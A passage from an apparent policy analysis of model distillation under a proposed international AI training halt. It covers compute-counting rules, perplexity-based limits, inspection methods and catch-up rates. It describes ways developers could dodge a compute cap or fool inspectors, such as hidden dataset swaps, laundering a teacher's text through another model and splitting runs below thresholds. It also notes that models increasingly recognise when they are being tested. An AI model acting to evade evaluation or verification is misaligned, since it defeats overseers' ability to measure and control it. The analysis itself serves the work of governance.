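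The obvious remedy is to keep a running total of compute for each model. The second run in the example would then bring the total to 1.8×10^22 and require a report. But a file of weights does not record how its developer produced it, so inspectors would depend on the developer's own account. A developer could also train ten copies of a model, each in a different subject and below the threshold, and merge them into a single student, much as DeepSeek merged its specialists. The merged model's total should include the compute used for all ten copies, but an inspector who saw only the last step would count only that step.

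### Counting the teacher

European law already counts some of what the MIRI draft leaves out, though for a different purpose. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on general-purpose AI models with an annex on training compute. The thresholds in these rules determine a developer's legal duties and do not ban anything. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language will usually count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, an amount typical of training a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe.

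Under the EU guidelines, developers must count all computation that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to the trade publication PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. So if a company runs its own teacher to write training text, the compute used to generate that text counts towards the student's total. For a distilled version of a larger model, the total includes the compute for both the original model and the distillation, according to a legal blog post, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A small version of a large general-purpose model therefore remains a general-purpose model in law.

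These rules would have very different effects if a halt adopted them. The table applies them to the two students above. R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train. Claude's size is not public, so the second column assumes a closed teacher with 200 billion active parameters that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Each row adds to the one above it.

| What the rule counts | 4 billion tokens from R1 | 100 billion tokens from a closed teacher |
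|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 7.7×10^20 | 1.9×10^22 |
| plus the writing of the teacher's text | 1.1×10^21 | 5.9×10^22 |
| plus the base model's pre-training | 3.5×10^24 | 3.5×10^24 |
| plus the teacher's own training | 7.5×10^24 | more than 10^25 |

Counting the teacher's text makes little difference. If the student reads every token once and the developer keeps all the text, the teacher's share divided by the student's share is

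(2 × teacher parameters) / (6 × student parameters)

so the writing costs more than the training only when the teacher is over three times the student's size. In neither column does the extra amount move the run across a threshold. It would also be awkward to collect the figures. A developer that buys text from a closed service knows how many tokens it bought but not how large the model is, so the seller would have to certify the compute or the coalition would have to set a standard rate per token. Text can be reused, too. If someone publishes 4 billion tokens from R1 and a hundred developers download them, the coalition has to decide whether to charge each developer for the writing, divide the cost among them, or ignore it because it happened before the halt.

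Counting inherited compute, by contrast, would make the cap too broad. Both students would exceed 10^24 FLOP because of the base model alone. The coalition would be banning all further training, however small, of any model that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A hospital would need an exemption to spend an afternoon teaching Qwen2.5 its own format for patient notes. The draft lets the coalition's technical body exempt medical and other safe uses, but under this rule that body would have to exempt most of what small companies now do with open-weight models.

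Including the teacher's own training in the count also requires deciding which models are teachers. Much of the recent text on the web came from chatbots, so a developer who trains on web pages will unintentionally train on some of it. A rule would need a threshold for how much of a model's text a student can train on before that model counts as its teacher.

Inherited compute might work better as a trigger for review than as part of the cap. For instance, the coalition could require approval for any distillation from a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever the size of the student's run. This would resemble the European approach, under which models with a high compute count are subject to duties but not banned. It would cover the 13-hour run, although inspectors would still have to find out about it.

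### Capping ability instead of compute

All of these counting rules use compute to estimate how capable a model will be, and the estimate becomes less reliable every year as training methods improve. According to Barnett, the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. If the compute needed for distillation fell by even a factor of 3 a year, the 100-billion-token student would need less than 10^22 FLOP after about seven months.

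In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit that would not have this weakness. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A developer gives the base model text it has not seen, records the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next, and calculates

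log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p

where n is the number of tokens. This is the same loss that pre-training tries to minimise. A log-perplexity of 0.69, in natural logarithms, means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and predicted further transformative capabilities as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He gave the example of waiting for a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also called for limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI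 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The main attraction of a perplexity limit is that it doesn't loosen as training becomes more efficient. A developer with better methods reaches the limit with less compute but still has to stop there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for tracking progress. He also quotes a commentator who considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

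Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,400. The one that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.08, while the one that splits it into 1,800 has a log-perplexity of 0.78 and looks far more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, as long as everyone used the same test text.

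Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it that a complete pacing system would have to mitigate. Loss measures only the base model, so it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to solve science problems and write code.

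Distilling into a base model leaves this measure unchanged too. Both students above use the same Qwen2.5 base model, and its perplexity is the same whether its owner later trains it on 4 billion tokens from R1, 100 billion from Claude, or none. A limit on base-model perplexity would therefore not restrict this kind of catching up. Measuring the finished student's perplexity would not help much, since training on worked solutions can make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text even as it gets better at mathematics.

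Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress such a limit would miss by comparing open-weight reasoning models released at different times whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on code instead of web text. If it held for closed models too, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once developers had no other way to improve. Some of the gain may come from distillation, because many open-weight developers train on the output of stronger models, and that part would run out if those models stopped improving.

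A common limit on ability, measured by perplexity, would also change who can catch up. Under a compute cap, the leaders keep models that nobody else may train from scratch, so newcomers stay behind unless they distill. A perplexity limit would allow every developer to train up to the same level by any method, so followers with enough chips could match the leaders' base models without a teacher.

Regulators could instead limit how well the finished model performs on tests. Distillation weakens the usual objection that nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, because the teacher already exists. An official deciding whether to approve a run could look up the teacher's scores on tests of hacking or biology and assume that the student will score no higher, or only slightly higher. Checking that the trained student stays within the limit is harder. Scher (2026), in *Verifying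 Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that testers cannot yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

### What inspectors could see

Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer has to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. A developer who submitted the 100-billion-token run would therefore show the inspectors every answer it had collected. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The coalition's technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, during training and can test the finished model.

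The inspectors would learn more from the data than from the code, because fine-tuning code is the same whether a teacher model or a person wrote the text. If the technical body approved fine-tuning but not distillation, the inspectors could enforce the difference only by finding out who wrote the text. On-policy distillation is easier to spot, because the program has to load or contact the teacher during training.

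Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, suggests several forms that a rule on data might take. The coalition could limit how much AI-generated text a developer uses, which models may generate it, or which subjects it covers. To enforce the first kind of rule, inspectors could run software that detects AI-written text. Such software makes mistakes on individual documents, but the inspectors only need to estimate a share. If s is the true share of AI-written documents, t the fraction of these that the software catches, and e the fraction of human documents it flags by mistake, then the share it flags is

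f = s × t + (1 − s) × e

Suppose the software catches 80 percent of AI-written documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. It would flag 12.5 percent of a collection of web pages in which one document in ten came from a chatbot, and 80 percent of a collection made up entirely of teacher answers. The two collections would be easy to tell apart, even though the software misses a fifth of the teacher's answers.

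It would be harder to tell which model wrote the text. A developer could have an approved model rewrite a forbidden teacher's answers, keeping the reasoning but changing the style. Solutions in mathematics and programming, which made up most of DeepSeek's set, are probably also harder to trace to their author than essays, because there are fewer ways to write a correct proof or a short program.

A dishonest developer could also submit one dataset and train on another. Scher cites proposed methods for verifying what data a model was trained on, but says they need more research before anyone can rely on them. The MIRI draft provides for a simpler check, in which inspectors rerun some of the declared work. They could train one checkpoint on the declared data for a short stretch and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer had secretly added teacher text in that stretch,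 the two would not match. Inspectors could do this at a few random points with a small fraction of the original compute, but would have to allow for tiny numerical differences between chips.

Inspectors could also look for clues by testing the finished model. The technical body would know roughly how well models of a given size and training budget usually perform. If a student did much better than that after a small training run, inspectors would have reason to ask where its data came from. Scher regards such unexplained gains as grounds for further investigation, not as proof of a violation.

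None of this applies to training runs below 10^22 FLOP, even in a monitored facility. Training the 4-billion-token student on 1,000 H100s there would take about 13 minutes. The monitoring equipment might detect that the chips were training a model, but the run would be legal and nobody would be entitled to see the data.

The coalition could lower the threshold. In an emergency, the head of its technical body can do so immediately, for up to thirty days, before the United States and China have to agree. To cover the 4-billion-token run, the new threshold would have to be below 7.7×10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in less than a day. Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. With the lower threshold, many small companies that adapt open-weight models would have to start filing reports.

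A lower threshold would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They consider reducing the permitted unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to eight, but the 13-hour run would then take only 27 hours. Scher's later paper calls a cluster of about eight H100s, or a project of about 10^21 FLOP, effectively undetectable, and the smallest distillation run uses less compute than that. Under a lower threshold, developers who obeyed the agreement would report such runs, but inspectors would have little chance of finding a developer who didn't.

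## How close a student comes to its teacher

DeepSeek ran the same tests on R1 and on the students it distilled from it, so the scores show how much of R1's ability the students acquired. The four students in the table started from Qwen2.5 models and trained on the same 800,000 examples, so they differ mainly in size. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH is a set of mostly easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has four-option graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The scores, from *DeepSeek-R1*, are the percentages of problems solved on a single try.

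| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The largest student comes close to R1, trailing by about two of the 30 AIME problems in a year. The 14-billion-parameter student is only slightly worse, but below that size the scores drop quickly and unevenly. Programming scores drop first. The 7-billion-parameter student keeps 95 percent of R1's score on MATH and about 70 percent on AIME and GPQA, but only 57 percent on LiveCodeBench. GPQA scores also make small students look closer to R1 than they are, because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. Counting only the points above that level, the 7-billion-parameter student keeps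 52 percent of R1's score and the smallest student keeps 19 percent.

The smallest student keeps 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but solves only about a quarter as many programming problems, so judging it by MATH alone would badly overrate it. Even the best student looks weaker on some measures. DeepSeek rated its models on the scale that the contest site Codeforces uses for human programmers, and R1 got 2,029 points while the 32-billion-parameter student got 1,691. Under the Elo formula behind such ratings, a competitor 338 points behind finishes ahead about one time in eight.

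DeepSeek also ran a nearly controlled test of distillation on two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. One was trained on R1's answers, and the other went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, without a teacher. The distilled copy scored 72.6 percent on AIME and 57.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, against 47.0 and 40.2 percent for the other copy. The reinforcement learning probably also used more compute. If each step used 512 answers, as in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning of its large model, and the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, the run took about 10^22 FLOP, four times as much as three passes over the teacher's text would take.

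### How much compute a teacher saves

Benchmark scores do not translate directly into compute saved. In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that distillation lets a developer get very close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It pieced this together from R1's students, a model called Olmo 3 and OpenAI's mini models.

R1's students needed several times less pre-training than an ordinary model would need to reach the same scores on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch AI found it suspicious that the saving varied so much between two tests, so it looked for cases in which a distilled model kept about 95 percent of the original performance across many fields.

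Olmo 3, an open model from the American nonprofit Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, training compute is proportional to tokens, so Olmo 3 needed a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one part of Ai2's method, so it accounts for at most that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, judging by how fast they run. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

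This evidence is thin because one case measures tokens and the other parameters, and OpenAI has not said how much text its mini models trained on. But the estimate gives a rough idea of what distillation could do under a compute cap. If the saving is fivefold, a developer who trained a new student up to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would get about the same result as training with 5×10^24 FLOP without a teacher. That is half the compute used to train the smallest of the 30 or so models above 10^25 FLOP. A developer who started from Qwen2.5-32B, which took 3.5×10^24 FLOP, would get the equivalent of about 1.8×10^25 FLOP, which is within the range of that group but well below its largest models.

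Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities, and the scores of R1's smallest student fit that view.

### Teacher strength, student size and data

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied these relationships more systematically. Working mostly at Apple, they trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students matched the teacher's probabilities throughout pre-training. They then measured each model's loss on ordinary text, where lower is better, and fitted a formula to the results:

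L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants. The second term measures how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The factor g makes this term larger as the teacher improves relative to what the student could have achieved by ordinary training, because a much better teacher is harder to imitate.

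A better teacher can produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Suppose a teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2. If a small student's imitation term rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its loss, which is the sum of the two, rises from 2.6 to 2.7. If a larger student's term rises only from 0.1 to 0.15, its loss falls from 2.5 to 2.35. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss.

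They also compared distillation with ordinary training. With enough compute or text, ordinary training always does at least as well, though a larger student takes longer to reach that point. If the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training is the better choice from the start. Distillation is the better choice when a teacher already exists and the student's budget is limited. Both conditions would hold during a halt, because teachers would remain from before it and the cap would limit the budget. However, these experiments used small models and required the teacher's probabilities, and they measured how well a model predicts text, not how well it reasons.

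Students that learn from written reasoning do not reliably benefit from stronger teachers. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each teacher's solutions. Qwen3-14B averaged 77.1 percent on four mathematics benchmarks after learning from R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and 76.8 percent after learning from a teacher with only 4 billion. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.3 percent itself, but the same student averaged only 66.7 percent after learning from it. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of teacher. After training on R1's solutions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 28.1 percent, while the smaller, newer Qwen3-4B averaged 55.8.

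To predict which teacher will suit a student, Yang and colleagues take each token of the teacher's text and record two things about it. One is its rank among the tokens the student would have considered at that point. The other is its surprisal, −log q, where q is the probability the student gave it. They then calculate

rank-surprisal ratio = average rank / average surprisal

A low ratio means that the student would seldom have written the text itself but still ranked its tokens high among the possible next tokens. Such text contains something new that the student is nearly able to produce. Across the teachers and students tested, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' later scores. A follower could calculate the ratio on a small sample before paying for a full dataset.

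*OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes an open collection of reasoning data, reports the same effect. Students of QwQ-32B scored higher than students of R1, by 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics, although R1 was the stronger model on most of the paper's tests. So how close a student comes to its teacher can be a poor guide to how close it is to the frontier, because the best available teacher may not be a frontier model.

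### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023 there was good evidence that distillation copied little more than style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised manner, and raters without expert knowledge could miss their mistakes.

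Training on more of ChatGPT's text did not help, but using a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models. Their one clear success had a narrower goal. A student trained only on about 6,000 answers to questions about facts in Wikipedia quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions.

When DeepSeek trained R1's students less than two years later, it used much better base models and nearly 30 times as much teacher text. Unlike the earlier text, this text excluded wrong solutions and included the reasoning as well as the result. *The Distillation Game* (2026) isolates the effect of including the reasoning, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After training on questions and answers alone, the student solved 3.4 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. After training on reasoning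 from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it solved between 52 and 55 percent.

The gain was much smaller on MATH, whose problems are harder. The student solved 11.3 percent of them after training on answers alone, and between 12.1 and 16.3 percent after training on written reasoning. Written reasoning seems to help most with problems already within the student's reach. That would also explain why the base model matters so much.

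### Facts and benchmark tuning

Learning to reason does not fill gaps in a student's knowledge. A model picks up most of its facts in pre-training, and a few billion tokens of worked solutions contain relatively few new ones. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports small models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, before and after they learned to act as agents. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's records lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 72.7 to 71.8 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 68.3 to 67.6. Average scores across four general benchmarks hardly changed. The training did little damage but added no general knowledge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models also tend to do badly on tasks that require recalling many facts.

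A follower could teach its student missing facts by asking the teacher about them, as the Wikipedia experiment did. But it would have to do this subject by subject, and may not know where the gaps are. For some purposes, it could let the student look things up instead.

Tuning to benchmarks is another reason to distrust a student's scores. If a developer collects teacher text that resembles a well-known test, the student will improve on that test more than on other work. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially prone to this. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models look a bit closer to the frontier than they are.

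Tests that played no part in development can help show whether a student's gains come from tuning to the benchmarks. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used such tests in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, which covers agentic tasks, where a model carries out many steps on a computer. They trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records of GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, doing such tasks. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 22.8 to 44.8 percent. They had used two of these benchmarks to choose their training data and kept the other five for the final evaluation. The average gain was about 22 points in both groups, so tuning to the two benchmarks cannot explain it. Gains on the other five ranged from 3.5 points on a programming test to 41 on one that involves medical records.

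### Long tasks and trial and error

Students fall further behind as tasks get longer. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro invent and carry out tasks on six websites. They kept the 2,322 attempts it judged successful and trained Qwen3.5-9B on them. The last column shows how much of the original gap between student and teacher the training closed.

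| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena: other tasks on the same websites | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 52% |
| MiniWoB: elementary web actions | 63.2 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 50% |
| WorkArena: simple tasks in unfamiliar business software | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 39% |
| VisualWebArena: tasks that depend on images | 28.5 | 33.9 | 49.0 | 26% |
| WorkArena++: longer tasks in the same business software | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 | 19% |

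The student improved on software that did not appear in its training, so it learned something general. But the teacher still succeeded four times as often on the longer tasks. Qwen3.5-27B, an undistilled model three times the student's size, matched the student on WebArena and solved twice as many of the longer tasks, so size helped more than distillation on those tasks.

If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, it completes n steps with probability p^n. A teacher with p = 0.98 succeeds on a seven-step task 87 percent of the time, and a student with p = 0.95 succeeds 70 percent of the time. On a 30-step task, their success rates are 55 and 21 percent. This formula ignores that real models can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, but a student that is slightly less reliable at each step will usually fall well behind its teacher over a long task.

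Practice, as well as examples, seems to make models more reliable on long tasks. Raoof and colleagues compared several ways of training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and averaged the results over three agentic benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 2.7 |
| reinforcement learning only | 3.6 |
| distillation only, brief | 15.1 |
| distillation only, 10,000 examples | 15.9 |
| brief distillation, then reinforcement learning | 21.7 |

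Reinforcement learning did almost nothing for the model before distillation, because it succeeded too rarely to have much to learn from. After some distillation, reinforcement learning added 6.6 points, and the model learned to work more directly, with less aimless searching through files. A teacher cannot supply this practice, because it depends on the student's own mistakes, but better examples can make up for some of the missing practice. In another experiment, a model distilled from 10,000 records, each at least five steps long, averaged 19.9 without any reinforcement learning.

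In the same experiments, GPT-5.3-Codex did better on these benchmarks than any of the four other teachers Raoof and colleagues tried, but its students did worst, averaging 11.9 percent against 18.2 for GLM-4.7's students. One possible reason is that OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning. The choice of tasks mattered even more than the choice of teacher. With the same teacher, students averaged 18.8 percent when trained on the best source of tasks and 2.0 percent when trained on the worst. Collecting more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 records, while rewriting the tasks to make them more varied kept scores rising. A follower with unlimited access to a frontier model would still need a large supply of good problems.

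### The dispute over Chinese models

Anthropic and the US government both regard distillation as a major source of Chinese progress. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said competitors could acquire powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. In a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

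Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. But the documents contain little information about how much it helped. In one paper, researchers in Shanghai trained a Qwen model on about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1. In another, from February 2026, researchers used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, although the model was by then almost two years old and far behind the frontier.

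Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, has made the most detailed criticism of the official view, going through Anthropic's figures company by company for Interconnects. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, which he considers negligible for a model like DeepSeek-V4. Moonshot had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, those two together would come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Even so, he doubts that distillation was crucial, or that anyone could easily express its effect as months of lead.

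The amount of text alone doesn't determine how much a student gains. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4.3 billion that greatly improved R1's students. But those students started with little skill in long reasoning, whereas DeepSeek's own models already reasoned well by the time it was questioning Claude.

In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation is losing influence. Developers use it mainly to give a model its first examples of a new kind of work, such as research-level physics. A long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning follows, and it accounts for more of the final result than it used to. He also thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, came too late to have taught Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two of the strongest Chinese models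 of that summer.

Distillation is also so common that its effect is hard to isolate. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled from OpenAI. If leaders and followers both benefit, distillation narrows the gap only if followers benefit more. Epoch AI thinks they do, because a company with little compute can use a rival's model to make up for it.

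The two sides could accept all of this evidence and still disagree, because they dispute what Chinese developers would have achieved without American teachers. For the small agentic model from Raoof and colleagues, the share of the gain credited to the teacher depends heavily on the comparison. Distillation and reinforcement learning together raised the model's score by 19.0 points. Distillation came first and added 12.4 points, or 65 percent of the gain. But without distillation, reinforcement learning would have added only 0.9 points, so removing the teacher would have lost 18.1 points, or 95 percent. A critic can point to the large gains that come after distillation, and an official can reply that those gains would not have happened without it.

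The second comparison comes out very differently for a stronger base model. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to start from. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, just short of R1's 79.8. (Its base model may have learned from other models' text on the web.) When DeepSeek tried the same method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, they hardly improved. Chinese companies with large base models and enough chips for reinforcement learning can therefore probably do without American teachers, though it would take more time and money. Smaller developers depend on those teachers much more. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies the most. It also predicts that Chinese data companies will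 fill the gap, as they do for American developers.

A halt would make it harder for a follower to catch up without a teacher. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 1.3×10^22 FLOP, estimated the same way as for Qwen2.5-32B. The MIRI draft would allow a run of that size on an existing base model, with approval, because it is about an eighth of the post-training limit. A follower could therefore repeat what DeepSeek did at the start of 2025. But developers have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning since then, and a follower under the cap could not simply match that increase or pre-train a much larger base model. Text from a pre-halt frontier model would be one of the few ways left to benefit from those larger training runs, so distillation could matter more during a halt than it does now.

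## How fast the gap closes when the leaders stop

Once the leaders stop, the time a follower needs to match them depends mainly on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. This fall is called catch-up algorithmic progress. If a leader first reaches some level of ability with 10^26 FLOP and another developer reaches it a year later with 10^25 FLOP, the rate is 10× a year. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better data and distillation also contribute, along with better methods.

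Catching up is different from algorithmic progress at the frontier, which is the extra ability that better methods give a developer at levels nobody has reached before. Measuring this progress properly would require training a model with old methods at today's scale, which nobody does. Catching up may be faster than frontier progress because a follower knows the result is possible, can often work out how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. It may be slower if the biggest improvements only help in the largest training runs.

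### Estimates of the catch-up rate

Until late 2025, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was 3× a year, which the MIRI draft also uses. It comes from a 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues examined models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pre-training. Scher had accepted this estimate, but in December 2025 compared it with models released since GPT-4 and found a much higher rate.

Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured ability with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At five-point intervals on the index, Scher picked out the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Scher then fitted a straight line through those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach the level fell each year. At 30 points, for example,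 five models set successive records between December 2024 and September 2025, and the fitted line shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 17 a year.

The median across twelve levels was 16× a year. The mean, using Scher's subjective weights, was 57×, but it depends heavily on the 45-point level, where the line falls about 30,000× a year. Without that level, the weighted mean is about 25×. Scher gave no weight to levels of 50 and above, which had less than two months of data. During a halt, a follower would be trying to reach the top of the scale, where there is the least evidence.

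As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8×10^23 FLOP to train, one eleventh as much as Qwen2.5-72B, but scored higher. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given score would fall by a factor of at least 47 a year.

Scher forecast that the training compute needed to reach a given score would fall by a factor of 20 over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 after about 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training, and Scher expected some model to reach 65 with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP by September 2026. Current scores can't be used to check the forecast, because Artificial Analysis has since moved the index to harder tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that even Claude Fable 5 scored only 60 on the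 version in use in June 2026.

An Epoch AI essay on software progress lists Scher's figure alongside results from the 2024 study, a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues that used three methods, and a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The essay ends with its author's guess.

| Estimate | Compute needed falls each year by | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× |
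| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Scher's forecast | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI essay | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are not all of the same kind, but they overlap so much that the estimates hardly contradict each other. The essay cautions against fitting lines to a handful of models, as Scher did. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute. Treating that one pair as a trend would imply that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, a year.

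### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, first objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for Scher's result. Many people think their developers used enormous compute to make up for poor methods, which would make it easy to match these models with far less compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16× and the mean fell to 44×, and Shah withdrew the claim.

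Shah also thinks catching up with Grok or Llama should have a separate rate from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a combined figure fits neither group. Scher granted that the data here are weak, since most closed models have no good compute estimate and so are missing from the analysis. For example, OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier, plausibly with less compute, and including it would have made the line for that level less steep. Shah expected the missing models to bias the overall rate downwards, if anything. But this objection matters more for a halt than the previous one, because followers would mostly be chasing efficient closed models, which the analysis covers worst.

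Shah also pointed to the spread of the results. Even among models with the most reliable compute estimates, the rate ranged from 1.15× at one level to about 19,400× at another. Scher replied that this was a reason to distrust any exact number, but that even the lower results were mostly above 3×.

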